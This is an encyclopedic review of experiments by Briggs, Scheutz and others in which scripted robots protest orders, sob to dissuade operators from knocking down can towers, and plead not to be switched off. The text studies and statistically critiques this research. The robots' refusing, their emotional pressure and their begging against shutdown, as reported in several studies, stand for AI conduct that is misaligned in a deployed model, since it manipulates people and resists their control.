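# Gordon Briggs's experiments on robots that protest and show distress

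## The question, the theory and the tower task

Between 2012 and 2015 Gordon Briggs, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues at Tufts University in Massachusetts ran a series of experiments to find out whether a robot that judges a command to be wrong can talk the person out of it. In the basic experiment, a participant told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of drinks cans, and the robot protested, or stated an objection, when the order concerned a tower it had just built. If the participant insisted, the robot added a scripted distress display in which it knelt, lowered its head into its hands and made sobbing noises. About half of the people who faced a protesting robot left the tower standing.

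Briggs was a doctoral student when the work began and later moved to the US Naval Research Laboratory. Scheutz, who trained in philosophy and formal logic as well as computer engineering, directed the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts. Briggs and Scheutz published two experiments in 2012 in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress*. Their longer 2014 article, *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, added a third.

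### Why a refusal may not be enough

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgement into machines, had already designed several ways for machines to make such judgements. In an interview with Mirsky (2016) for *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs traced much of the public interest in the subject to Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor" for military robots, a component that checks a planned use of force against a formal version of the laws of war and blocks it if it would violate them.

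Briggs and Scheutz think that a robot needs three competencies for its interactions with people to have ethical outcomes. It has to perceive the situation correctly, judge whether an action is acceptable in that situation, and steer the interaction so that the human behaves ethically too. Researchers had worked mostly on judgement. Briggs and Scheutz chose steering because a robot's sound moral reasoning achieves little if the person in charge can ignore it.

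Briggs and Scheutz began with an operator who knows that an order will have unethical consequences and to some degree wants them. A robot that simply obeys has no influence on this person. A robot that refuses or shuts itself down makes the order harder to carry out but doesn't change the operator's intention, and the operator may get the same thing done by other means. Briggs and Scheutz also expected that future control systems might let human operators override a refusal, and they wanted something that would discourage operators from doing so lightly. They proposed that the robot argue and look upset, which gives the operator a social reason to stop. They conceded that no display will stop someone completely set on a course of action, though it might stop someone who is wavering.

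An operator who has given an order by mistake is an easier case. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) imagine a person ordering a robot to walk off a cliff. An objection alerts the person if the order was a mistake, and a refusal at least protects the robot's owner if it was malicious. The tower experiments concern the harder case, in which the person understands the objection and has to decide whether to care.

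Findings from other groups gave some reason for optimism. Robots had shifted people's choices in a decision task by contradicting them, and had persuaded people to give money. But persuading someone to donate is quite different from persuading them to withdraw an order.

### Four ways of believing a robot

A protest works only if the operator takes it seriously, which a person can do in several ways. Rose, Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2008), in *Empirical Investigations into the Believability of Robot Affect*, had argued that the usual notion of "believability" was too vague to test. One existing definition was the extent to which users come to believe that they are observing a sentient being. Rose and colleagues thought this too strong. In their example, a robot's cry for help can move a listener who is certain that the robot feels nothing, while the engineer who programmed it may find the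 cry perfectly realistic and feel only relief that it works. Either of them would give a muddled answer if asked whether the robot was "believable".

They therefore split the notion into four attitudes. Briggs and Scheutz used a revised version of this scheme, with the labels Bel1 to Bel4.

| Sense | What the person does | Example in the tower task |
|---|---|---|
| Bel1 | Responds to the robot as to a more sophisticated agent, whatever they think it is | Offers the protesting robot a compromise |
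| Bel2 | Has an inner reaction like the one a living being would arouse | Feels uneasy when the robot sobs |
| Bel3 | Correctly recognises what the behaviour depicts | Sees that the kneeling robot is "crying" and has not broken down |
| Bel4 | Ascribes to the robot the mental state they would infer in a human | Concludes that the robot is sad about its tower |

Recognising the display as crying (Bel3) will not dissuade anyone by itself, but a participant who mistakes the sobbing for a motor fault is unlikely to react to it as sobbing. The relation between Bel2 and Bel4 is harder to settle. A participant may feel a pang, reflect that the robot has no feelings to hurt, and repeat the order. If only Bel4 changes behaviour, a protesting robot works only on people who hold a false belief about it, whereas if Bel1 or Bel2 is enough, it can also work on people who know it has no feelings. Briggs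 and Scheutz said that they were concerned with the operator's conduct and had no interest in producing either state for its own sake, but someone still had to find out whether that conduct depends on these states.

The "computers as social actors" hypothesis of Clifford Nass and his colleagues gave grounds for thinking that Bel1 might have some effect on its own. It holds that people apply social rules to machines even when they know they are machines. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people did so "mindlessly", for instance by extending gender stereotypes to computers. The proposed explanation is evolutionary. Because humans depend on one another, they may have benefited from treating anything with signs of agency, the capacity to decide and act for oneself, as if it were a person. The hypothesis differs from anthropomorphism in the strict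 sense, which is a conscious belief that the thing has human characteristics. In the table's terms, it predicts Bel1 without requiring Bel4.

The best-known evidence concerns politeness. In 1994 Nass's group had people take a lesson from a desktop computer and then rate its performance. The ten people who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while the ten who answered on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5, as though the first group were sparing the computer's feelings. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that the effect holds only while a technology is new to its users, but allows that today's participants may assume all computers share their data and may therefore have been polite to both. *The Artificial Personality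 Model* (2026) still treats the core assumption as valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception.

If people's responses depend on novelty, the tower task tested the hypothesis under favourable conditions, because a talking humanoid that cheers about a tower of cans was probably new to most students in 2012. They might not respond the same way to the tenth such robot.

### Robots that had pleaded before

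Robots had pleaded with people in earlier experiments. For *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had participants at Eindhoven University of Technology play the colour-guessing game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a tabletop robot with a movable face. Depending on the participant, the robot gave clever or poor advice and was courteous or pushy. The experimenter then told each participant to switch the robot off with a dial, which, according to the instructions, would permanently erase its memory and personality. The robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

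People who had played with the clever, courteous robot took 34.5 seconds on average to switch it off, compared with 11.8 seconds for those with the less clever, pushy one. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, although the experimenter did not press them and they were free to leave it on. The four groups had only eight or eleven members each, and Bartneck and colleagues urged great care with the results. The robot begged in every group, so the comparison shows how its earlier manner affected people's hesitation, but not how the begging affected it.

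*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent a quarter of an hour with a humanoid robot, Robovie, which showed them an aquarium, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Then a second experimenter interrupted the game and ordered the robot into a closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair, that the experimenter had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of the dark. Afterwards, 54% of the children said it was not all right to have put the robot in the closet. The figure was 98% for a person in a similar situation and zero for a broom. Sixty per cent thought Robovie had feelings. The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, and only 37% of them objected to the closet.

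Many of the children treated the robot as a moral patient, a being that can be wronged or harmed. But they had only watched someone else give the order, and disapproving of it in an interview required no sacrifice. Briggs and Scheutz wanted to know what adults would do if they gave the order themselves.

Both of these were Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that seems to act by itself. Kahn and colleagues said they used this method because it lets a robot do things it could not yet do unaided and gives every participant nearly the same session. The illusion can be strong, as 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie. The method suited Briggs and Scheutz particularly well because a script and a hidden operator let them study how a robot might steer an interaction without first building one that perceives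 and judges. The drawback is that participants may correctly suspect remote control and discount the protest for that reason.

### The tower task

The robot was a Nao, a commercial humanoid that stands 23 inches (58 cm) tall and weighs 9.5 pounds (4.3 kg), according to Briggs and Scheutz's account for Scientific American, *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*. The participants were Tufts students, who began by reading instructions to command the robot by voice to knock over three towers of aluminium cans wrapped in red, blue or yellow paper. Toppling one tower was enough to complete the task, but knocking over more cans was better, since the purpose was to test the robot's capabilities fully. Participants therefore had a mild reason to go for all three towers, but they could spare the red one without breaking any rule.

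The sheet listed four commands the robot would understand. Participants could tell it to find the tower of a given colour, knock that tower down, or stop, and they could end the session by saying "We're done."

The experimenter then led the participant to the room and left, on the pretext of checking a microphone headset. As soon as he had gone, the robot said hello, set the last can on the red tower and raised its arms in triumph. It introduced itself as Noah the Nao, pointed to the tower and said, "It took me a long time and I am very proud of it." When the experimenter came back and carried the robot to the middle of the room, it waved goodbye and asked for people to be careful around its tower. He gave the participant the headset and left to operate the robot.

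The robot obeyed orders about the blue and yellow towers. When told to find one, it turned until it faced the cans and reported success, and when told to knock it down, it walked straight into them. If the participant gave an order that was not on the sheet, the robot turned a full circle and replied that it did not know what the participant was referring to. In the non-confrontation condition, it treated the red tower the same way as the blue and yellow ones.

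In the confrontation condition, the robot protested the first three orders to knock down the red tower, more strongly each time. To the first it replied, "Look, I just built the red tower!" To the second it objected that it had worked really hard on the tower. At the third it cried "Please, no!" and began its distress display. It always gave in at the fourth order, walking slowly towards the tower with its head down, then kneeling and sobbing again just before or after the cans fell.

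A participant might insist until the robot sobbed, stop it, send it to another tower and come back to the red one later. To handle such cases, the script tracked the level of confrontation and reset it to two if it was higher when the participant sent the robot elsewhere. If the participant then returned to the red tower, the robot would refuse at least once more before complying.

The confrontation condition had two versions. In the same-robot condition, the robot that protested had built the tower. In the different-robot condition, a robot called Nao-7 finished the tower while a second robot stood to its left and appeared to watch and celebrate. The experimenter then took Nao-7 away, and the participant gave commands to the second robot. It made the same protests on Nao-7's behalf, in the third person. Later studies changed the robot's body, voice and wording.

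### What Briggs and Scheutz expected

Briggs and Scheutz counted a participant as having refrained if the red tower was still standing at the end. They also noted the order of the commands, which showed whether the participant had redirected the robot to another tower after a protest, and how far the confrontation had gone. Participants then answered a questionnaire, mostly on nine-point scales, about how comfortable they had felt giving each order and how they saw the robot. The researchers set out six hypotheses.

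- H1: People who meet a protest will be more hesitant to knock down the red tower than people whose robot simply obeys.
- H2: They will also report more discomfort about knocking it down.
- H3: Among people who meet a protest, those who feel more uncomfortable will be more hesitant.
- H4: Among the same people, those who ascribe more agency to the robot will be more hesitant.
- H5: People will be more hesitant when the protesting robot built the tower itself than when another robot built it.
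- H6: People will behave in the same way whichever robot built it.

H1 is the practical question, and H2 tests whether the display achieves Bel2. H3 and H4 are about why some people give way and others do not. H3 is that the inner reaction (Bel2) drives the decision, and H4 is that the belief in a mind behind the behaviour (Bel4) drives it. Briggs told Mirsky that they had at first expected such factors to have a strong effect. The measure for H4 is rather loose, though, because several questions asked whether the robot seemed autonomous or remote-controlled, and a person can think that a machine runs itself without thinking that it is sad.

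The experiment tests H5 against H6. Under H5, people hold back to spare the robot whose work they are about to destroy, so a protest from the robot that built the tower should have more effect. Under H6, they hold back to spare whichever robot is sobbing in front of them, so it should not matter which robot stacked the cans. The comparison favors H6, which predicts no difference, because an experiment with 13 people in one group and 14 in the other can easily miss a difference that exists.

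## Whether protest changed what people did

The first experiment compared ten Tufts students whose robot obeyed every order with ten whose robot protested about knocking down the red tower. All ten students with the obedient robot had it knock the tower down, but four of the ten whose robot protested did not. Briggs and Scheutz then ran a second experiment with 13 more students in the same-robot condition to look into why only some people gave way. The third experiment put 14 students in the different-robot condition.

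| Experiment | Condition | Refrained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-confrontation | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | Confrontation, same robot | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | Confrontation, same robot | 8 of 13 |
| 3 | Confrontation, different robot | 7 of 14 |

In all, 19 of the 37 people in the confrontation condition refrained. One of them, in Experiment 2, never ordered the robot to knock down the red tower and so never heard a protest. Without that person, the count is 18 of 36.

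More people hesitated after a protest than refrained altogether. In Experiment 1, eight of the ten people who met a protest redirected the robot, though some later came back and knocked down the red tower. The other two had saved the red tower for last, so they had no other tower to send the robot to. Everyone who could redirect the robot did, but they gave up little by doing so, since the instructions encouraged them to knock down the other towers anyway.

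The protest also made people less comfortable giving the order. On a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 9 (very comfortable), students with the protesting robot rated their comfort in ordering it to knock down the red tower at 5.0 on average, compared with 8.5 for those with the obedient robot. Since 5.0 is the middle of the scale, the typical participant was hardly distressed. One wrote that the crying "really did make me uncomfortable", and another admitted to being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. Participants also rated the protesting robot's comprehension at 7.9 out of 9, compared with 4.1 for the obedient one, although both worked from the same list of four commands.

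### Ten people in each group

With groups this small, the difference between four and none could be luck. Briggs and Scheutz used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this lopsided if the protest made no difference. Suppose that four of the 20 students would have spared the tower whichever robot they met. There are 4,845 ways to pick four people out of 20, and in 210 of them all four come from the protest group. The probability is therefore

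p = 210 / 4,845 = .0433

which is just under the conventional threshold of .05.

This is a one-sided test, which counts only results in which the protest group refrained more often. Briggs and Scheutz chose it because they expected a protest, if it had any effect, to make people more hesitant. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, in which all four come from the other group, and that doubles the figure to about .087. The one-sided choice is defensible because H1 predicted the direction, but the main behavioural result of Experiment 1 is not significant under a two-sided test. The 2012 paper omits a zero after the decimal point and gives the value as .4334, which would be no evidence at all. Briggs and Scheutz gave the correct figure in 2014.

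Only Experiment 1 had a group that met no protest. None of the ten people in it spared the tower, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 31%. The rate is probably above zero, because one person in Experiment 2 never gave the order to knock the tower down. Apparently it was enough for that person to have watched a robot finish the tower and heard the request to be careful around it, as all participants had.

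Pooling the three experiments strengthens the evidence that protest changed what people did. Comparing all 37 people in the confrontation condition with the ten in the control group gives a one-sided p of about .003. But the later participants were not randomly assigned to protest or no protest, so the pooled figure assumes that they would have behaved like the control group if their robot had simply obeyed.

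The comparison between the two robots provides much weaker evidence. Eight of 13 people refrained from toppling the tower when the protesting robot had built it, and seven of 14 did when another robot had. (In the discussion section of their 2014 article, Briggs and Scheutz write that six of the 13 toppled the tower, but their results imply five. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) They inferred that the protest influences people more than which robot built the tower. That may be so, but these numbers would also fit a true refusal rate 40 percentage points higher when the protesting robot had built the tower.

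### Who gave way

Under H3, discomfort drove the decision, so people who refrained should have reported more of it than people who insisted. Briggs and Scheutz found no significant difference, though in 2012 they called their measure "rather crude" and suggested trying others. The two groups had also usually seen different amounts of distress by the time they filled in the questionnaire. Anyone who toppled the red tower heard three protests and watched the robot sob, whereas someone who refrained might have stopped after the first mild objection. This difference could have hidden a real tendency for easily upset people to refrain.

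The evidence on agency looked stronger at first. In Experiment 2, participants who toppled the tower were more inclined than those who didn't to believe the robot was remote-controlled, averaging 7.6 against 4.4 on a nine-point scale. On a second scale, from 1 (remote-controlled) to 9 (autonomous), they averaged 3 against 6.13. In 2012, Briggs and Scheutz took this as support for hypothesis H4, although answers about how human the robot seemed showed no such difference. They reasoned that people who think the robot is autonomous, and so don't suspect a hidden operator, may take its sobbing as a sign of a state to avoid, even if that state is nothing like human sadness.

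In Experiment 3, participants who toppled the tower no longer differed from the others in how autonomous they thought the robot was. The different-robot group rated its robot as more autonomous than the same-robot group had (7.2 versus 4.9), but did not refrain more often. Briggs and Scheutz had not expected the higher rating. They suggested that a robot that objects on another robot's behalf may seem more socially sophisticated, or that people may find it hard to believe that one operator is running two robots. They concluded in 2014 that their data did not strongly support H4.

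Causation in Experiment 2 might have run the other way. Participants answered after the task, and someone who has just made a robot sob has a motive to decide it was only a puppet.

The result might also have been due to chance. The questionnaire had many items, and Briggs and Scheutz tested them one by one without stating any correction for the number of tests. At a threshold of .05, about one test in twenty comes out significant when there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The difference in comfort in Experiment 1 (p = .0001) would still be significant after correcting for several hundred tests. The two results on autonomy (p = .03 and p = .027) would not be significant after correcting for even two.

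Several other findings from the questionnaire look fragile for the same reason. In Experiment 3, people who toppled the tower felt more strongly that the robot had been following their gaze, which Briggs and Scheutz thought might be a sign of guilt. But the two participants who were most sure of it expressed no regret and only wanted to try the towers in a different order. Women who had toppled the tower seemed less keen to meet robots again, but Briggs and Scheutz pointed out that this result depended on two people out of 27.

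The two groups differed more clearly in how annoying they found the robot. Across Experiments 2 and 3, people who toppled the tower rated the robot more annoying than those who didn't (3.4 against 1.6) and less cooperative (5.7 against 7.7), perhaps because they thought it had a duty to obey.

### Whether sparing the tower was ethical

The 2012 paper stated that protests and emotional displays "can promote ethical behavior in human subjects." The tower task can't establish that, because knocking over drinks cans at an experimenter's request is hardly wrong. One could as easily argue that a participant who agreed to test the robot fully and then spared the tower did the job less well.

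The robot also gave the same kind of reason for its protest every time, so the experiments don't show whether people give way more readily to a good objection than to a bad one. Briggs and Scheutz raised this question in 2014, asking how people would react to a robot that mistakenly saw an ethical problem. If people gave way just as often, a robot's poor judgement would not make its protests less effective.

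A couple of participants tried to negotiate. One went beyond the permitted commands and told the robot, "I want you to knock down the red tower and then rebuild it." There was also an offer to help the robot rebuild. A student in the same-robot condition tried to trick the robot by rebuilding the fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping that it would walk through both. All of them responded to the robot as they might to a person (Bel1), but the student did so to get round its objection, which shows that a robot can engage people socially without dissuading them.

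Participants also lost little by giving way to the robot. Briggs and Scheutz acknowledged that there was no reward for finishing, that the stakes were low and that people met the robot only once. They doubted that many would spare the tower if a large sum of money depended on toppling all three. But they thought someone who expected to deal with the same robot again might be more reluctant to upset it.

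Experiments by other groups suggest that people will sometimes accept a small inconvenience to spare a robot that seems distressed. Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands let people put off a boring task by shaking a robot; the longer they shook it, the longer the delay. In heise online's *Study*, she reports that most people had no problem shaking an unresponsive robot but chose the boring task as soon as the robot made miserable noises. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot* adds that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot that can feign distress.

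But not every study found this effect. In *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots*, Hsieh and Cross (2022) had participants play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a robot. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The robot's displays of negative emotion did not change how willing people were to cooperate with it. The result deserves some weight because the study was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data.

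### Robots that asked to stay on

The best independent evidence that a plea can change behaviour comes from the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, analysed the choices of 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

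The robot told 43 of the participants, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. Thirteen of them (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 participants whose robot stayed silent. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 13 to 43, and Fisher's exact test gives p < .001, whether one-sided or two-sided. The plea almost certainly had an effect, but 70% of the people who heard it still switched the robot off.

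People who switched the robot off waited 10.0 seconds on average after it pleaded with them, compared with 4.7 seconds when it was silent. Nearly all of the delay came from people whose robot had kept to the task. They waited 14.4 seconds, while those with the chatty robot waited 6.2. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the chatty robot to be harder to switch off. They suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with people's impression of the businesslike robot, and that people needed time to make sense of it. Times varied enormously among people with the businesslike robot, so a few very slow participants may account for much of the average.

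The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for it, six said they did not want to act against its will, and three said the choice had been theirs. Two hoped the robot would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Much as in the tower experiments, what affected people's feelings did not always affect their behaviour. Participants liked the chatty robot better and, as a result, felt more stress after the decision, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on.

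Horstmann and colleagues gave people a choice, so nobody who left the robot on was disobeying an order, though on average participants placed the experimenter's remark about halfway between a request and a free choice. The experiment shows that a plea can influence a fairly open decision, which is easier than persuading someone to abandon an instruction.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, tested whether people would follow an instruction to switch off a robot that asked them not to. At the University of Debrecen in Hungary, they told 106 students beforehand to switch a Nao off at the end of a task. When the student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) did not comply straight away, but everyone switched the robot off in the end. The 33% includes people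 who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, so it measures how many people stopped to check, some of whom might never have refused outright. Every participant heard the plea, so there is no comparison with a silent robot.

People's working relationship with the robot made no significant difference to whether they switched it off, although Őrsi and colleagues had expected people to heed the robot more if they had worked with it as an equal. Thirteen of 38 equal partners did not switch it off, compared with 10 of 35 people who had supervised it and 12 of 33 who had only talked to it.

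Their other main conclusion, that people with more positive attitudes to robots are more likely to leave the robot on, is weakly supported. In a direct comparison, people who switched the robot off did not differ significantly in negative attitudes from those who left it on (p = .388). A statistical model with all the possible predictors was not significant either. Negative attitudes were a significant predictor (p = .033) only in a smaller model with three predictors, which they chose after trying several versions. Horstmann and colleagues had found a link between attitudes and hesitation. In their study, people with strongly negative attitudes switched the robot off just as quickly whether or not it objected.

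In the smaller model, leaving the robot on was also linked with tension. This seems to contradict Briggs and Scheutz's finding that discomfort made no difference, but the tension score partly measured the outcome it was supposed to predict. Two of its four questions were about whether participants had been unsure about switching the robot off and whether they had found it hard to choose between the robot and the experimenter, and those who said they were unsure counted as not switching it off.

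Nobody seems to have published a replication of the tower task or of the Duisburg-Essen experiment in 2025 or 2026. Recent work has looked more at what people think than at whether they change their minds about an order. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse unsafe commands, participants read short scenarios and rated the robot's response for qualities such as trust and blame. In Oberlender and Erel's *It was Tragic* (2025), a researcher asked 40 students to switch off a robotic arm that made no plea, and all of them did. When the arm's motors all cut out at once, 17 of 20 students described the movement in negative terms, often as dying. When it slowly folded itself up first, 17 of 20 used neutral terms such as going to sleep.

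## Whether the robot's body, voice or wording mattered

Briggs, Scheutz and colleagues ran two more tower experiments, in which they changed the protesting robot's body and then the medium of its protest. Because every participant faced a robot that protested, the comparisons can show what makes a protest more or less effective, but not whether protesting works at all. The only baseline for that is still the ten people in Experiment 1 whose robot obeyed without protesting.

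### A humanoid and a wheeled robot

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (2014), Briggs, Gessell and colleagues compared a Nao with an iRobot Create, a wheeled relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. They modified the Create to match the Nao's size. As in Experiment 3, the robot that took the orders had watched another robot build the red tower. Both types of robot protested in the same words. The researchers tested 32 students and discarded five sessions for technical faults, such as a badly built tower.

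Four of the 13 people with the Nao refrained (31%), as did three of the 14 with the Create (21%). The difference is far from significant (one-sided p = .4539).

That doesn't show that the two bodies work equally well, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 24 percentage points in the Create's favour to 42 in the Nao's. The Nao group was also close to a repeat of Experiment 3, in which seven of 14 people refrained. Those two groups met the same kind of robot in the same situation, yet their results differ by 19 points, twice the gap between the Nao and the Create.

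The Create could not kneel or lower its head into its hands, so the two robots differed in how they showed distress as well as in body. If a human shape and a visible display of distress both make people more reluctant, the Nao had two advantages over the Create. That makes a very large effect of either one less likely, but the experiment could not have separated the effect of the body from the effect of the display.

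Briggs and colleagues had designed the study to compare two hypotheses about why people ascribe agency to a robot, one giving more weight to human-like looks and the other to human-like behaviour. They found no significant difference in agency ratings between the two robots either, and took this as support for the behaviour hypothesis. Briggs repeated that interpretation in *Overselling* (2015), where he warned against exaggerating what robots do. But both robots talked in the same way, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of behaviour. Measuring it would require a humanoid and a wheeled robot that each protest to some participants and obey others.

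The conclusion would be useful if it held, because robots for hospitals or armies will probably have whatever shape suits the job. But the Create's result is weak evidence that its protest had any effect. Comparing its three out of 14 with the none out of ten in Experiment 1 gives a one-sided p of .18.

An independent study with similar robots also found little effect of appearance. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) had 60 people search radar images for hostile vehicles while a coach gave them feedback. When a participant asked to stop, the coach urged them to keep practising. The coach was a person, a Nao or a modified Roomba, either in the room or on a video link. On a scale of human likeness from 0 to 100, the Nao scores about 46 and the modified Roomba less than 1, but this difference only weakly affected how far people complied. A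 second study, with people used to a strict chain of command, gave the same result. People complied less with all the robots than with the human coach.

Other findings are mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites four studies in which a robot's human likeness had no significant effect on compliance, and one in which people complied more often with a robot security guard if they perceived it as more human-like.

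A robot's looks seem to affect how people feel when they watch someone mistreat it. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people one of three short videos. Viewers reported less anger on average when a man-made "spider" lost its legs one by one (3.04) than when people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot (4.19) or struck and taunted a humanoid (4.12). But the videos differed in the kind of abuse as well as the robot. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who appear to have analysed the same 201 people in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, add that the people kicking the two more human-like robots were laughing. Some of the anger was clearly about those people, as when one viewer asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

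These results are compatible with the tower experiment. The difference in anger is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and an effect of that size would usually not reach significance in a comparison of 13 people with 14. The viewers were also judging somebody else's conduct. A tower participant who made a robot sob would be more likely to feel guilt than anger, and guilt scores were only 0.45 points higher for the humanoid than for the spider, a difference that was not significant. Looks may also matter less once a robot starts to talk. Briggs and colleagues had already questioned how much studies that show people pictures of robots can reveal about live interactions.

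### What the robot was "supposed to" do

In the appearance study, refraining correlated most strongly with participants' opinion of whether the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower. They rated this afterwards from 1 (no) to 9 (yes). Those who refrained averaged 3.9, and those who toppled the tower averaged 7.7 (p = .0008). The two groups' agency ratings did not differ significantly.

This result is more robust than the earlier ones on autonomy, since it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for about 60 tests. But the data behind it are in some doubt, because the reported statistics imply that the test covered only about 20 of the 27 participants, and the paper doesn't explain why.

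As with the autonomy ratings, the larger problem is that people answered after they had acted, so their choice may have produced the belief. Those who insisted had also seen the robot give in and walk towards the cans, which may have suggested to them that knocking the cans down was part of its job.

Participants also read the phrase in different ways. When asked what it meant in the questions about the towers, 15 of the 27 referred to what the task required, six to how someone had designed or programmed the robot, and two to the overall purpose of the task. The other four attributed some agency to the robot without quite defining the phrase. One wrote that "the robot felt morally conflicted by my command."

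Participants also answered a more general question about how far the robot was supposed to obey. About 13 took "supposed to" to mean "designed to", five thought that robots in general ought to obey humans, and three mentioned only the duties of this task. The remaining six thought that the robot could have chosen otherwise but should still have obeyed. One said that "in spite of their personal feelings they should default to my commands."

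That answer helps to explain why ratings of agency predicted behaviour so poorly. A person can believe that a robot has feelings (Bel4) and still expect it to do its job, as an employer might with a reluctant employee. The Nao's users rated it as more obliged to obey than the Create's users rated theirs (7.0 against 5.2). Briggs and colleagues had expected people who saw more agency in a robot to rate its obligation lower, out of respect for its autonomy. They then suggested that only something with some agency can have obligations. The F statistic and p-value they print for the difference between the two robots do not match, so it's unclear how much weight the result deserves.

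Six of the seven people who refrained explained why. Five mentioned the robot's possible distress or their own unease, including one who "felt too guilty" to go on. The sixth gave the robot low agency ratings and wrote, "I doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower." This person counts as having refrained, but gave up because the robot didn't seem to work.

### Spoken and written protest

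All the earlier protesting robots had spoken aloud. Nass had suggested that a human-like voice alone can lead people to treat a machine socially, so it was unclear whether people were responding to the voice or to what the robot said. For *When Robots Object* (2015), Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz ran the task with 42 Tufts students and a Nao that had built the red tower itself. The robot spoke to half the students and communicated with the other half through text on a laptop, which beeped to draw attention to each message. In the laptop version, a crying emoticon replaced the sobbing, but the robot still knelt and lowered its head into its hands.

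Eight of 21 people (38%) refrained after a spoken protest, and 11 of 21 (52%) after a written one. The difference is not significant (two-sided p = .536), and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points more refraining after speech to 44 points more after text. The researchers alternated between speech and text from day to day rather than assigning people at random.

Briggs and colleagues nevertheless concluded that speech probably causes slightly more hesitancy, because they read a Bayesian analysis as showing that the share of people who toppled the tower was most likely lower with speech. But in their own counts, 13 people toppled the tower after a spoken protest and ten after a written one, which gives no reason to prefer a voice. The analysis may have scored refraining as 1 and toppling as 0, which would reverse the sign of the difference.

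They do suggest that a protest can work without one. After a written protest, 11 of 21 participants refrained, compared with none of ten in Experiment 1 (one-sided p of about .004), though the two groups come from separate experiments.

Speech and text differed more in the reasons people gave for sparing a tower. Of the six people in the speech group who gave a reason, four cited the robot's emotional display and two its general reluctance. In the text group, 10 of 11 cited its reluctance and one its crying posture. This is tentative with so few answers, but people who read the protest seem to have spared the tower at least as often as those who heard it, without being moved by the robot's distress. "Reluctance" is vague, though, and could cover both participants who respected the objection and those who thought the robot would never comply.

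Twenty-nine of the 42 students redirected the robot after a protest. Sixteen of those 29 refrained, compared with only three of the 13 who didn't redirect it, so redirecting may have predicted the outcome better than Briggs and colleagues thought. They judged it a poor predictor from the results of the 29 who redirected.

Briggs and colleagues named two controls that the experiment lacked. The first is a robot that refuses without giving a reason. They believed that hearing a reason made people reconsider, but every robot in the series gave one, so nobody knows whether a bare "no" would work as well. The second is a robot that protests without showing distress. They thought the distress display was unlikely to matter much, because the Create couldn't act out distress with its body and the Nao with the laptop couldn't sob. But the Create could still sob and the Nao could still act out distress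 with its body, and Briggs and colleagues agreed that someone should test a robot that does neither.

The 2014 paper also proposed having the robot protest more times before it gives in. This would show when people start to infer that the robot will never obey, and therefore how many of those who refrain have merely given up.

### Seven groups together

Across the five experiments, seven groups of people faced a protesting robot.

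| Experiment | Protesting robot | Refrained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nao, built the tower | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 2 | Nao, built the tower | 8 of 13 | 62% |
| 3 | Nao, watched another build it | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Appearance | Nao, watched another build it | 4 of 13 | 31% |
| Appearance | Create, watched another build it | 3 of 14 | 21% |
| Speech and text | Nao, spoken protest | 8 of 21 | 38% |
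| Speech and text | Nao, written protest | 11 of 21 | 52% |

The papers don't give a combined figure, but the rows add up to 45 of 106 people, or 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 52%. With groups this small, the shares would often vary this widely by chance. A chi-squared test of whether all seven groups have the same underlying rate gives p = .36.

In their 2021 article, Briggs and colleagues put the share of people who refrained at roughly one-third to one-half, which matches the overall figure but leaves out the extremes of 21% and 62%. They also wrote that the protests repeatedly dissuaded people, regardless of which robot had built the tower, what the protesting robot looked like and whether it spoke or wrote. Some people did refrain in every group, but the later experiments had no obedient robot for comparison, so they measured only how many people refrain when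 a robot protests. Those measurements were also too imprecise to rule out large differences between robots.

### Rebukes, questions and offers of help

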